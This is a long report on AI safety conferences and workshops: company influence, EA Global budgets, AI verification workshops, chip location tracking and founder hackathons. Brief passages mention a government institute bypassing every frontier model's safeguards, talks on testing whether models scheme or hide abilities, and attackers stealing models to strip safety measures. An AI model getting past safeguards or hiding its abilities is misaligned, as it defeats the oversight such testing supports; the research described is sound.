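These workshops can also correct outsiders' misunderstandings of published results. In Seoul, Noam Brown of OpenAI discussed a cybersecurity test on which GPT-5.5 had scored 82% and its predecessor 79%. The older model had come close only by taking much longer to answer, so the scores greatly understated the difference between the two. Brown recommended testing models with several different amounts of computing power and extrapolating from the results, because a test that uses too little could make a dangerous model look harmless. This advice is useful to anyone who designs safety tests, at a company or elsewhere.

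Company employees may also be able to run experiments on models that academics can't inspect. This advantage is partly exaggerated, since employees told Transformer that access varies within companies and that some of them have little more than academics do. An academic should ask what the company researcher can use, and whether the company will let them share the results, before planning a joint project.

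The limits on what employees may say are more serious. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a "much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. He added that researchers avoid projects if they expect the company to block publication. An academic at a workshop may therefore hear accurate results from company staff and still get a misleading picture, because the worst results are never presented. Independent speakers can provide some of the missing information. In San Diego, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute reported that his team could still bypass the safeguards of every frontier model it had tested, although this now took much longer for some of them.

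Companies also influence which problems other people work on. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a model's internal mechanisms in detail. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety has called the enthusiasm for it "misguided" and attributes that enthusiasm to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the funders associated with them. At San Diego, Neel Nanda explained that his interpretability team at Google DeepMind had given up its most ambitious goals in favour of methods that help with today's models. Academics benefit from hearing such reasons directly, but if many of them also change direction, there may be too few people left working on the original goals to find out whether they were achievable.

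At the London workshop, Zhijing Jin of the Max Planck Institute said AI safety researchers tend to overlook subjects such as harm to democratic values and the behaviour of many AI systems together. She argued that these need the kind of independent work that is possible in universities. Eight of the 34 speakers came from Google DeepMind and none from OpenAI or Anthropic, so Google DeepMind's priorities were much better represented than theirs.

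Hiring benefits the people hired, but not necessarily the field. Transformer reports that the average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff. A student who meets a company researcher at a workshop may get a job that suits her, while her university loses someone who would have taught others. Donors who want more safety researchers inside companies will see this as success, but those who want an independent field may be paying for the companies' recruitment.

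Excluding companies from research workshops would usually be a mistake. Their employees know a lot that is useful, and academics can question them in person, which they can't do with a published report. Critics can still speak when companies attend. At the Singapore workshop, Mark Brakel gave a lightning talk on the tactics that large AI companies use to resist regulation, and Johannes Heidecke presented OpenAI's plan for managing severe risks. Theoretical meetings can do without company staff more easily, because proving a theorem doesn't require access to anyone's model.

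### Company staff and policymakers

The argument for excluding company staff is stronger when officials are present. The proposed conference for safety, security and ethics researchers would have kept out most company staff because companies' lobbyists can meet policymakers much more easily than the other guests. The person who proposed it still felt uncomfortable about rejecting a senior applicant from a leading company.

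Officials who attend these workshops also risk appearing too close to the companies they regulate. The London workshop's speakers included two people from the EU AI Office, which oversees the companies' compliance with the AI Act, and eight researchers from Google DeepMind. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers. Now that it does, private conversations between its staff and a company they regulate could look improper even if neither side does anything wrong.

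Keeping company staff out of a conference does not reduce lobbying elsewhere. Officials will still hear the companies' claims, but in meetings where no independent expert can challenge them. Officials who write technical rules also need to ask what companies can measure and how much measuring it would cost. Safety researchers at a company may give a different answer from its lobbyists, although their employer can restrict what they say in public.

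FAR.AI holds separate events for policymakers. The most recent one in Washington had over 200 participants, according to *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026*. FAR.AI says its Brussels event in February 2027 will connect EU policymakers with "leading independent technical experts", but *Events* doesn't define "independent". It's unclear whether the term includes someone who left a company last year but still owns its shares.

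An organiser can limit which company representatives attend and for how long. Technical staff could answer officials' questions in one session, with independent researchers present to dispute the answers, and then leave before the officials discuss what to do. The organiser could exclude lobbyists altogether. Officials would still get the companies' technical knowledge.

### Rules on sponsorship, disclosure and recruiting

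Nobody has tested which rules work best, but organisers can learn from what others already do. The simplest way to avoid a sponsor's influence is to not need its money, and philanthropy can afford to fund a research workshop, which costs about $1,100 a head. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI says that having a variety of funders helps it stay independent. An organiser who accepts company money could apply the same idea by limiting each company to a small share of the funding, and by counting free venues and computing credits as money. Sponsors should have no say over speakers or admissions, and the organiser should publish what each sponsor gave.

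Sponsors can gain influence in less obvious ways. Noeon Research, a partner company of the 2026 Technical AI Safety Conference, supplied both the moderator and one of the four members of a panel on AI safety. The published agenda gave their affiliations, so attendees could see the connection, but an outside moderator would have been better. The registration notice also said that the organisers might give attendees' names, affiliations and email addresses to sponsors unless the attendees objected. Some people who come to criticise AI companies, or who haven't told their employer that they are looking for a job, would prefer to keep that information private, so organisers should ask permission before sharing it.

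Disclosure should cover financial interests as well as employers. Speakers and programme committee members could list any second job, recent company employment and shares in AI companies. Committee members should not decide on talks by their own colleagues. Company speakers could say at the start whether their employer had reviewed the talk, so that the audience would know to ask what was missing, even if the speaker couldn't answer. The same rules should apply to non-profits and funders, including the host, because they also have research agendas to promote.

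Limits on what is broadcast or repeated let company staff speak more freely without making the whole event secret. The rules in *Seoul Alignment Workshop 2026* make every conversation at the venue and every message on the event's app off the record unless the person speaking clearly agrees otherwise. Speakers in the main room can choose to go on the record, and the organisers tell the audience which sessions this applies to. At Oxford, the agenda marked Krakovna's talk on testing whether models scheme as "not broadcast", so only people in the room heard it.

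The Seoul rules for journalists would work for recruiters too. Journalists there had to wear a press badge and couldn't alter the press label on their app profile. An organiser could require similar labels for anyone who is hiring or lobbying for a company, so that a student would know before a one-on-one what the other person might want. A ban on recruitment would be hard to enforce and would hurt the newcomers who came partly to find work. It would be fairer to keep recruitment out of the research sessions and set aside an hour for it, open to universities, non-profits and government institutes on the same terms as companies.

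## Large networking conferences and what they cost

EA Global conferences each draw about 800 to 1,600 people, including many who work on AI safety or want to, while the largest Alignment Workshop had just over 300. An EA Global conference typically costs more than a million dollars, so funders reasonably ask what they get for the money and whether smaller meetings would work as well.

### A conference built around one-on-ones

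According to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *What are EA Global and EAGx Events?*, admitted applicants get access to the Swapcard app one or two weeks before the event. They fill in a profile with their work, what they want to discuss and what help they can offer. Then they browse other profiles and request meetings, choosing a time and place. Talks and workshops run alongside the meetings, and there is usually an organisation fair, where employers and charities have stands.

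According to *A reflection on EA Global London* (2025), the 1,596 people at the June 2025 conference probably held more than 10,000 meetings over the weekend. If nearly all were one-on-ones, each person averaged about a dozen, or about six hours of conversation if each lasted half an hour.

Talks matter less here than at a research workshop. The Centre also supports EAGx conferences, smaller regional versions run by local organisers. The organisers of EAGxAustralasia 2025, which had 242 attendees, assumed that fewer than half would be in a session at any given time, so they ran fewer sessions. They also dropped the Friday keynote, because no single talk suited both newcomers and experienced people, and held the organisation fair that evening instead. Each organisation first had 30 to 45 seconds on stage to introduce itself. Hutton and Loughhead (2025), in *EAGxAustralasia 2025 Retrospective*,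 thought these introductions gave attendees a better idea of whom to approach. A third of registrants asked for a "buddy", but many pairs never met, mostly because one person was ill or didn't get in touch.

In 2024 the Centre accepted 84% of its 3,460 applicants, according to *EA Global admissions bar*. When several readers asked why it required applications at all, the Centre replied that many conversations happen by chance, at lunch or after a talk, so less suitable attendees would make the event worse for everyone, and senior people might stop coming. This is plausible, but the Centre hasn't tested it. Applications had also fallen from 5,988 in 2022, and the Centre suspects that an exaggerated reputation for selectiveness puts off some people it would gladly admit. An organiser who accepts most applicants should therefore publish the acceptance rate.

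It is unclear how much of EA Global concerns AI safety. The Centre's account of London 2025 doesn't break down attendees or sessions by cause. The closing session, on effective altruism's relationship to AI safety and its broader importance, drew more than 400 people, a quarter of attendees. Two of five outcomes that the Centre publicised from London 2024 were about AI policy or governance. The emphasis may differ at regional events, since none of the six sessions that EAGxAustralasia attendees most often praised had AI in its title.

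A funder interested only in AI safety should ask the Centre what share of attendees work on it, because the cost per relevant attendee depends on that share. If half the attendees work on AI safety, a conference that costs $850 per person costs $1,700 for each of those attendees.

### The budget of EA Global London 2023

The Centre spent about £1.95 million on its 2023 London conference, or roughly £1,300 for each of about 1,500 attendees. Including salaries, software and office space would add around 25%.

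| Item | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Catering | £739,680 | 38% |
| Venue | £532,918 | 27% |
| Audiovisual services and recording | £170,976 | 9% |
| Travel grants | £110,000 | 6% |
| Printing and signs | £106,658 | 5% |
| Production company | £98,810 | 5% |
| Furniture hire | £33,611 | 2% |
| Other, including Wi-Fi, radios and the app | £161,317 | 8% |

Catering and the venue are best treated as a single cost, because most large venues require organisers to use the in-house caterer and to spend a minimum amount. The Centre's events team suspects that venues overcharge for food so that they can advertise a lower rent. By the time customers see the catering prices, they may feel it is too late to go elsewhere. Organisers can avoid this by getting both quotes before choosing a venue.

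Quotes for the 2023 Boston conference included $55 for lunch, $65 for dinner and $8 for a cup of tea. Three meals and a few snacks and drinks were expected to cost $550,000, and the Centre estimated that serving breakfast, lunch and dinner throughout would have cost about $1 million. Other suppliers charged similar prices. Renting one laptop for the technicians cost $1,000 a week, and each technician cost about $1,000 a day.

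Large venues have high running costs and often stand empty, so they have to recover a lot of money from each event. They also have little competition. After searching San Francisco, Berkeley and Oakland for several years, the events team knew of only four suitable venues for 1,500 people in the Bay Area. Finding a venue for EA Global is particularly hard because the conference needs one large area for meetings as well as several rooms for talks. The team considered dropping nearly all the talk rooms, which would have given it more venues to choose from.

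The team looked at some locations outside expensive cities and generally didn't find them cheap enough to justify moving, though it had not searched thoroughly. Outside a hub such as London or the Bay Area, more people have to pay for travel and hotels, so a cheaper venue may only shift costs from the organiser to the attendees. The people most in demand for one-on-ones, such as funders and experienced researchers, are also less likely to come if they have to travel.

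### The cost per person since 2022

EA Global conferences in 2022 and 2023 cost about $1,500 to $2,500 per person. The most expensive, in San Francisco in 2022, cost $3.6 million. After the collapse of FTX reduced the money available, the Centre cut its spending and asked attendees to pay more. The average cost per person fell from about $2,000 in 2023 to $1,600 in 2024. The average cost minus what attendees paid fell from $1,900 to $1,300. Lower spending accounts for about two-thirds of that $600 fall, and higher payments from attendees account for the rest.

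The 2025 London conference cost about $850 per person after ticket income. That figure is a poor guide to the cost of an American conference, because London was the Centre's cheapest location in 2024, when the Bay Area conference cost about $1,900 per person.

The default ticket price is $500, but students and people looking for work can request a free ticket. In 2024 attendees contributed about $675,000, an average of $235 each. One of the Centre's organisers defended the subsidy on the grounds that many attendees help others more than themselves. A senior researcher who spends the weekend advising students may gain little from it and would be unlikely to pay the full cost. This is a good argument for subsidising mentors and students, but a company that sends staff to recruit could pay the full cost of their places.

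The Centre for Effective Altruism planned three EA Globals for 2026, with one application form for all of them (*EA Global 2026*). The first was in San Francisco on 13–15 February and the second in London on 29–31 May. The Centre's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better* lists the third for New York on 16–18 October. In early May, Solar (2026), in *David Solar's quick takes*, reported more applications for London than the year before and expected it to be the biggest EA Global yet. London's final attendance and cost don't appear to be public. For 2027, Solar announced conferences in San Francisco on 19–21 March and London on 28–30 May.

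### Which cuts did no visible harm

The Centre cut its spending on the venue and catering in London from about $1.7 million in 2023 to about $800,000 in 2024, although only around 100 fewer people attended. It stopped serving dinner on Saturdays and Sundays, offered fewer snacks, and hired someone to do work it had previously paid a production company for. In Boston it removed a stage and spent $55,000 less on audiovisual services, and only a couple of survey respondents complained that there were too few talks and workshops.

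Attendees were slightly more likely to recommend EA Global in 2024 than in 2023. Their average score for London 2025 was 9.07 out of 10, the highest the Centre had recorded, though only 523 of the 1,596 attendees answered. The number of new connections per person fell slightly in 2024 but was still the second highest on record. The team thought an earlier conference without dinner had been a little worse, but attendees had booked about as many meetings as usual.

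These surveys can't detect harm to people who stayed away. In 2024, 216 people cancelled because they couldn't afford to attend. Another 360 didn't come after being refused travel support for the Bay Area or London, though some may have had other reasons. Together, the two groups equal a fifth of the year's attendance. Travel grants made up only 6% of the London 2023 budget, less than audiovisual services, so an organiser who needs to save money should cut stages and recordings before travel grants.

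The Centre has since reduced waste in its travel support. People used about 98% of the support it approved for London 2025, up from 70–75% in the past. The EAGxAustralasia organisers warn that they received several fraudulent applications from people who wanted travel money in advance.

### Regional and online conferences

Regional conferences cost much less per person. Some figures in the table exclude travel support or ticket income, so small differences between them mean little.

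| Conference | Attendees | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| EA Global, 2024 | 2,870 at three events | $1,300 after ticket income |
| EA Global London, 2025 | 1,596 | $850 after ticket income |
| EAGx, 2024 average | About 3,000 in total | $580 after ticket income |
| EAGxAmsterdam, 2025 | 517 | €387 |
| EAGxAustralasia, 2023–2025 | 242 in 2025 | $382–452, excluding travel support |

Venue size seems to affect cost more than the city does. Organisers can fairly easily find venues for 200 to 600 people, often at universities, but few buildings can hold 1,500. The 2024 regional conferences included events in Sydney and Copenhagen, which are not cheap cities. The Centre once considered shrinking EA Global but concluded that this wouldn't reduce the cost per person enough. That may be true of a cut from 1,500 people to 1,000, but a conference of 500 can use a different kind of building.

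Hutton and Loughhead found university rooms cheaper than commercial venues, and the mix of classrooms and lecture halls suited the programme. But the dates had to fit around the semester, and the venue staff were less dedicated to the event. In 2025 they chose a commercial conference venue and were very happy with it. They also bought three cheap laptops for about the price of hiring display equipment for one weekend, and can reuse them every year.

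A conference can grow without costing more. Herbert reports in *EAGxAmsterdam 2025* that his team's event had 36% more attendees than the previous Dutch conference, while the cost per person fell from €586 to €387 and the total cost fell from about €223,000 to €200,000. Attendees reported about ten new connections each in both years.

Conferences with low budgets can still take a lot of work to organise. The six organisers of EAGxAustralasia spent about 1,580 hours on the 2025 conference, or six and a half hours per attendee. The 2023 conference took 23 organisers 2,440 hours, so a small team with clear roles may be worth paying for.

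Online conferences are cheaper still, although the Centre hasn't given a comparable price. Attendees make about half as many connections online as in person. One of the Centre's organisers said that a team interested only in the number of connections per dollar might run only online events, but he thought people were much less likely to change careers after one. The Centre has since expanded its online programme. In 2025 it launched EA Connect, which *CEA is growing again* describes as the largest event the Centre has ever held.

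### Whether a pub would do more good

When the Centre explained its costs in 2023, one reader suggested spending $2,000, about the cost of one place at EA Global, on hiring a London pub for an evening. About 100 people could come, which works out to $20 per person. The reader thought each person would gain less than at EA Global, but was willing to bet that they would gain more than 1% as much.

Another reader tried to calculate the difference. Suppose that the number of connections depends on the length of the event, *t*, and the square of the number of people, *n*:

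connections ∝ t × n²

The pub has a tenth as many people as a 1,000-person conference that costs $2 million, and they meet for a tenth of the time. A tenth of the people can form about a hundredth as many pairs, so the pub produces a thousandth of the connections. It also costs a thousandth as much, so the two are equally good value.

A third reader objected to the squared term, arguing that each person can fit only so many half-hour meetings into a day, however many people attend. The number of connections is then proportional to *t* × *n*, so the pub produces a hundredth of the connections for a thousandth of the cost, which makes it ten times better value.

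The third reader is right about the number of meetings. A larger crowd mainly gives people a better choice of whom to meet, so the average conversation at the conference would have to be ten times as valuable to justify the price. At London 2025, which cost $850 a head, it would have to be only about four times as valuable. Both figures leave out what attendees spend on their own travel, and including it would favour the pub.

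The Centre's organisers replied that they supported small events as well, and that some benefits appear only at a certain size. Experts will travel to speak to hundreds of people but not to a single room. Attendees from far away may be willing to make one trip a year, and someone looking for a new job wants to meet many kinds of employer. (A small event isn't always cheap either, since some residential retreats cost more per person than a regional conference.)

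The value of a larger crowd depends on what someone is looking for. A student new to AI safety can learn from almost anyone in the pub. A researcher who needs advice on testing whether a model is hiding its abilities may find nobody there who can help, but could find several suitable people among the conference's 1,600 profiles. Local meetings are probably better value for beginners and people who live in a hub. The large conference is easier to justify for specialists and people who rarely meet anyone in their field.

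### When AI safety needs a conference this large

EA Global is most useful to AI safety for hiring, finding funders and introducing people from different professions. MIT FutureTech (2026), a research group that studies the economics of AI among other subjects, sent eight people to London in May 2026, where they met staff from Longview Philanthropy, the research group Epoch and the British government's AI institute. A law professor and a state legislator who met at the 2024 Bay Area conference later worked together on an AI liability bill, and another attendee became a research fellow after meeting the manager of an AI safety fellowship. The Centre chose these successes from surveys that only 5–10% of attendees answer, so they don't show how common such results are.

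A workshop or closed meeting is better than a large conference for technical work that takes more than half an hour to explain, or for a confidential discussion between companies.

There seems to be no conference of 1,000 people devoted to AI safety alone. The second IASEAI conference came close, with more than 800, but it also covered AI ethics. The field has roughly 1,100 full-time staff, who could hardly fill such a conference, so most attendees would have to be students, academics, company employees or people from neighbouring fields. That mix would suit an organiser who wants to recruit, but established researchers might spend the whole weekend giving advice.

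A conference of about 500 people would avoid the most expensive venues and still offer far more people to meet than a workshop. At the average EAGx cost of $580 per person, it would cost about $290,000. Organisers of a more specialised meeting can also hold it in the same city as EA Global, at about the same time. *Sentient Futures Summit Bay Area 2026* announced a conference for 200 to 300 people on how AI affects animals and possibly sentient machines, in San Francisco one week before EA Global. The days immediately before or after EA Global would be more convenient for guests from abroad, because few can stay an extra week.

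## Linking safety researchers with hardware, security and start-up companies

Much of what AI safety researchers recommend, such as protecting models from theft, needs engineering that few of them can do. *The AI Security Landscape*, by Dan Lahav and Sella Nevo, explains that sophisticated attackers, including governments, could steal a frontier model and bypass its safety measures. Lahav runs the security start-up Pattern Labs, and Nevo directs a centre on AI and security at the research organisation RAND.

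Checking what a data centre is computing is harder still. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* lists the people this work needs, including cryptographers, specialists in data-centre networks, engineers who build hardware for high-frequency trading, and people who can sell to large companies. Few of them are likely to apply to an alignment conference.

Safety tests and monitoring tools also need customers, and events attended only by engineers leave those customers out. In February 2026, the organisation Fathom held a full-day workshop at the IASEAI conference in Paris on a market in which independent bodies would check AI systems. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, one of the workshop's two panels covered incentives that could make this market grow.

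### The assurance and verification workshop

Over 100 researchers and engineers came to the Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD), which FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety held alongside the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy on 17 May 2026. They discussed how outsiders can get trustworthy evidence about an AI system without seeing its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves and that companies most want to keep secret.

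FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports particular interest in proving which version of a model is running. If an auditor tests one version and customers use another, the test results may no longer apply. This proof would also help companies detect tampering by an insider, and Anthropic has publicly committed to building a prototype. The topic suits a workshop with companies because researchers don't have to persuade them to want the result.

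The participants compared several ways of getting such evidence.

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing | The chip signs a statement that it is running the expected code and model in an encrypted environment | Users have to trust the chip maker, and an attacker with physical access may get round the protection |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | A cryptographic proof shows that an output came from a particular model, without revealing the weights | Producing the proof takes far longer than running the model |
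| Recomputation | A checker runs some of the same inputs again and compares the outputs | Identical inputs can give different outputs, because even adding the same numbers in another order changes the result slightly |
| Analogue sensors | Devices outside the chip record its power use or other physical signs of activity | They give only a rough picture |

Current confidential computing is generally impractical for the largest models. Zero-knowledge proofs have typically taken over a thousand times as much computation as running the model. Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois presented a tenfold improvement, with results for GPT-2, a small model from 2019.

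Rough sensor data can be an advantage, because rival countries may accept a device that measures power use more readily than one that could leak commercial secrets. Outside measurements are also harder for a data centre's owner to falsify than reports from the owner's own machines. A power sensor might even reveal computation that the owner has not declared, which a cryptographic proof would not cover. Cryptographers and hardware specialists therefore need each other's methods, which is a good reason to bring them to the same workshop.

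FAR.AI's *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026) describes invited and lightning talks, small discussions, posters, demonstrations and free time. The event was closed, with the Chatham House Rule for participants and an off-the-record policy for the press, but FAR.AI later put the talks on YouTube. This compromise makes sense for engineers, who often need to show their work publicly but may not want to discuss a product's weaknesses in front of competitors.

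The organisers offered quick research grants, much like those at the Harvard and Scialog meetings, with a deadline of 8 June, three weeks after the workshop. Coefficient Giving was taking applications until 16 June for an incubator, a programme that helps people start organisations. RAND and two companies, Amodo and Lucid Computing, were hiring engineers to build prototypes. FAR.AI published its account only two weeks after the event, too early to report what came of these opportunities.

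The named speakers came from universities, non-profits, Anthropic and several small companies, but none worked for a chip maker. This gap matters because confidential computing depends on trusting the company that designed the chip. Nvidia's engineers could have told participants which proposals would work on its existing products.

Participants in a smaller workshop came closer to agreeing on something to build. The Future of Life Institute brought about 40 people to Berkeley for two days to discuss how countries could check that others were keeping to an AI agreement. According to Cankaya, who took part, they mostly agreed on a first product, which would let inspectors check a data centre operator's declaration of what its machines were doing. The inspectors would use devices attached outside the chips and a secure group of computers that could send out very little information, so neither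 country would have to trust the other's chips.

Engineers at the workshop became more interested in building small demonstrations, partly because they could build them from ordinary components. But participants concluded that mainland China had essentially no community working on treaty verification. Engineers in both China and the United States would need to trust a device for checking an agreement between the two countries, so including Chinese specialists early would be worth the diplomatic difficulty.

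### The AI Security Forums

The AI Security Forums are larger and cover topics from model theft to attacks by AI systems. Around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers attended the one in Paris on 9 February 2025, just before the French government's summit, according to FAR.AI's *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). The organisers planned for about the same number in Las Vegas on 7 August 2025, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON.

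About a third of the 26 speakers listed in the Las Vegas programme from the AI Security Forum (2025) had founded or were running a start-up. Lahav, who co-wrote a RAND report on protecting model weights and founded Pattern Labs, talked about what it takes to secure weights from outside the AI companies. Alexis Carlier of Asymmetric Security argued that very few projects were using AI on the most important security problems of advanced AI, despite a boom in AI-based cybersecurity. He was describing his own company's market, but a founder's view of where products are missing is useful to researchers choosing a project.

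Nora Ammann of ARIA, the British government funder, led an hour-long workshop on building verification into AI hardware. After a short introduction, small groups worked on ideas for different users, such as developers and auditors, and for devices on or off the chip. Evidence from other sciences favours this format over a lecture, though an hour is short for people who have just met. The forum also had a demonstration fair and an evening of food and networking.

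Founders could meet both investors and donors at the forums. The AI Security Forum directory includes an investor from TLV Partners, an Israeli fund of about $1 billion, and Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving, who also spoke at AViD. A company with a large potential market might suit the investor, while a tool that only treaty inspectors would use is more likely to need donor funding.

The Washington forum drew people from the groups missing from the AViD programme. About 150 people attended in 2025. The AI Security Forum (2026) lists Nvidia, four frontier AI companies and the Department of Commerce, which enforces export controls, among their employers. One of the three workshops was about protecting AI hardware. The organisers planned a second Washington forum for 18 June 2026. Their announcement details who attended the first but names no project or policy that resulted from it.

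### Checking where a chip is

The effort to track AI chips shows how an idea can move from research to a product and a bill, and how little of this may happen at gatherings. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but officials have no reliable way to find out where a chip goes after it is sold. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy that was available by May 2024, recommended estimating a chip's location from communication delays. AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite navigation is unsuitable because its signals often can't get through a data centre's walls and smugglers can fake them.

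Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the method. A trusted "landmark" server at a known location sends a message to the chip, which replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. The server measures the time *t* between sending the message and receiving the reply. Since nothing travels faster than light, the chip's distance *d* has an upper limit:

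d ≤ c × t / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 km per second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. A smuggler can delay a reply but can't speed it up. But a slow network can make a legitimate chip seem too far away, so the landmarks have to be fairly close to the data centres.

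The costs look modest. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips and an estimate that updating the chips' built-in software would cost less than $1 million. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy estimated that the system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year in total.

The method's weak point is the cryptographic key stored in the chip, which someone with physical access might extract and leave on a machine in Malaysia while the chip goes elsewhere. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. In small tests, this technique correctly recognised up to 100% of chips. Jonathan Happel works for the hardware-security company TamperSec and attended the Berkeley workshop, although nothing suggests that the paper came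 out of the workshop. Other researchers have since used network delays measured from 169 public probes to place a server within 44 km of its claimed data centre, without using a key from the chip maker.

Politicians took up the idea quickly. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reports that eight members of the House of Representatives introduced the Chip Security Act on 15 May 2025. Bill Foster was one of its sponsors, and FAR.AI's press release, reprinted in *Paris AI Security Forum 2025*, lists Foster's proposal among the concrete proposals discussed at FAR.AI's first policy conference in Washington about two weeks later. Since the bill came first, the conference can't have been the source of the idea, though it may have won the bill some support.

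Chip companies objected to the cost and the risk of losing foreign customers. Critics also compared location checks to the Clipper Chip, an American encryption chip from the 1990s designed to give the government access to private communications. The comparison is weak, because a delay check gives only an approximate location and doesn't need access to the data on the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests that honest customers could use the checks to prove that their chips have not gone to a forbidden buyer. Foreign governments may still distrust a chip with a tracking feature that American law requires.

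By July 2025 the bill no longer depended on one technology, as the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) also allowed inspections, certificates from American companies and other methods. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that this version allows up to a year before the requirement applies and calls for "periodic" inspections, which could give the people being inspected time to move evidence. Rehman claims no legal expertise but makes a good point about predictable inspections.

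Meanwhile, Nvidia was building its own system. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025) reports that in December 2025 it had optional software that estimated a chip's location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Three months later the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could meet the requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions. Foster has an interest in making this claim, but Nvidia's software supports it.

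At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that specialised cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its tracking software. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that later that week the last congressional leader whose approval was needed agreed to put the bill in the annual defence package. Congress has passed such a package every year for half a century, so the bill is likely to become law, though it had not as of early December.

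This is a warning to start-ups that a chip maker can add a feature to its own products once customers or governments insist on it. Independent testing may be a safer business, because governments have reason to doubt a manufacturer's checks on its own sales. Lucid Computing is working on both location checks and testing. Its co-founder Kristian Rönn spoke at a Foresight Institute gathering in Europe in 2024 (Foresight Institute's *Kristian Rönn*), but there is no sign that the gathering led to the company's creation. He also mentors researchers on location and identity proofs through the MATS training programme (MATS's *Lucid Computing*).

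Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a trial with 16 H100 chips at a government-funded research institute. Lucid will build a system to check where the chips are, what they are doing and which model they are running. The institute will then attack the system, using a test plan Lucid does not see in advance, and the results will be public even if the system fails. Lucid admits that nobody knows how to extend the method from two servers to 100,000 chips, and that it cannot detect computing on undeclared machines.

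Gatherings probably helped these people find each other. The AI Security Forum's participant list for its 2025 Washington event includes a fellow from the House committee on China, whose chairman supports the bill, and a lawyer from the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm. But the public record contains only a research report, a bill, a demonstration and a company's product, with no step that clearly depended on a workshop. Organisers who want to claim credit for such a result should ask participants soon after the event what they plan to do differently, before the outcome influences what they remember.

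### Hackathons and programmes for founders

Researchers who want to start a company can test an idea at a hackathon, an event where teams build something in a day or a weekend. Apart Research, which runs hackathons and mentors new researchers, held one for technical AI safety start-ups. Safe AI London's *Hackathon for Technical AI Safety Startups* offered prizes of up to $1,000 and a chance to continue in Apart's incubation programme. Only nine people attended the London site. An event that small can be worthwhile if one good team continues, but organisers need to follow the teams for at least a year to find out.

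Another hackathon had stricter commercial rules. *Hacking away at p doom* reports that each project had to contribute to AI safety or security and be capable of growing into the kind of large business that venture capitalists fund. A dozen teams worked for over 12 hours, competing for £2,000 in prizes. Matt Clifford, who chairs ARIA and co-founded the company-building programme Entrepreneur First, spoke first. He had also run Entrepreneur First's def/acc programme, which created companies building defensive technologies.

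Clifford's two positions show how closely private and public funding can be connected in this small field. Researchers may meet both an investor and a public funder through one introduction, but a project that doesn't interest a few influential people may struggle to find funding elsewhere.

Catalyze and Seldon also run programmes for founders, while Lionheart and Juniper invest in companies. Before joining a programme, a founder should ask what happened to its earlier companies, in particular how many still work on safety and who their customers are. Those answers are more useful than the number of companies in a cohort or the money they raised.

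Philanthropy can support products that investors would not fund. Longview Philanthropy, for instance, has asked for proposals on hardware for AI verification. Cankaya suggests that a verification company could publish its designs and charge for support, or operate as a non-profit. Publishing the designs would also help foreign governments trust an inspection device, since they are unlikely to install one that they can't examine.

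### A hackathon and career fair in San Francisco

A careers coach in San Francisco combined a hackathon with a job fair, apparently in 2026. About 65 people attended the hackathon on 18 July and submitted 34 projects. Participants could then show their projects at the career fair and "builders' summit" on 24 July as evidence of their skills. The organiser's account, *AI Safety Career Fair & Builders Summit SF*, lists 16 participating organisations, including TamperSec, the Center for AI Safety and Epoch AI.

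The organiser concluded that a hackathon is better than "just another summit", because conversations reveal little about someone's skills, while a project works like a short job trial. This conclusion seems to come largely from earlier coaching and was a reason for holding the hackathon, rather than a result of comparing the two events. It is still reasonable, because an employer can learn more from a security engineer's working prototype than from half an hour of conversation.

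The fair's organiser arranged for employers to interview promising candidates immediately afterwards, but none did, because they wanted to assess people through their own application systems. A hackathon project may help someone get an interview, but it doesn't seem to replace the rest of the hiring process.

Attendees were fairly positive about the event. In the survey, 56% reported new leads or connections, and another 16% were pursuing something they had not considered before. When asked what they remembered, 88% mentioned the fair and 59% mentioned one-on-ones or networking. Talks and workshops were less popular. Ten organisations rated the event 3.74 out of 5 on average, though two were consistently less satisfied than the rest. The organiser thought the event was less useful to employers that were already well known or needed very specific skills.

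That is a problem for hardware companies, which often need very specific skills. The organiser had also chosen to focus on operations staff, communications specialists and experienced people from the technology industry, even though many software engineers and other technical people were interested. A fair for chip and security companies would need a different guest list and enough vacancies. One participant complained that there were too few jobs for the number of people in the room.

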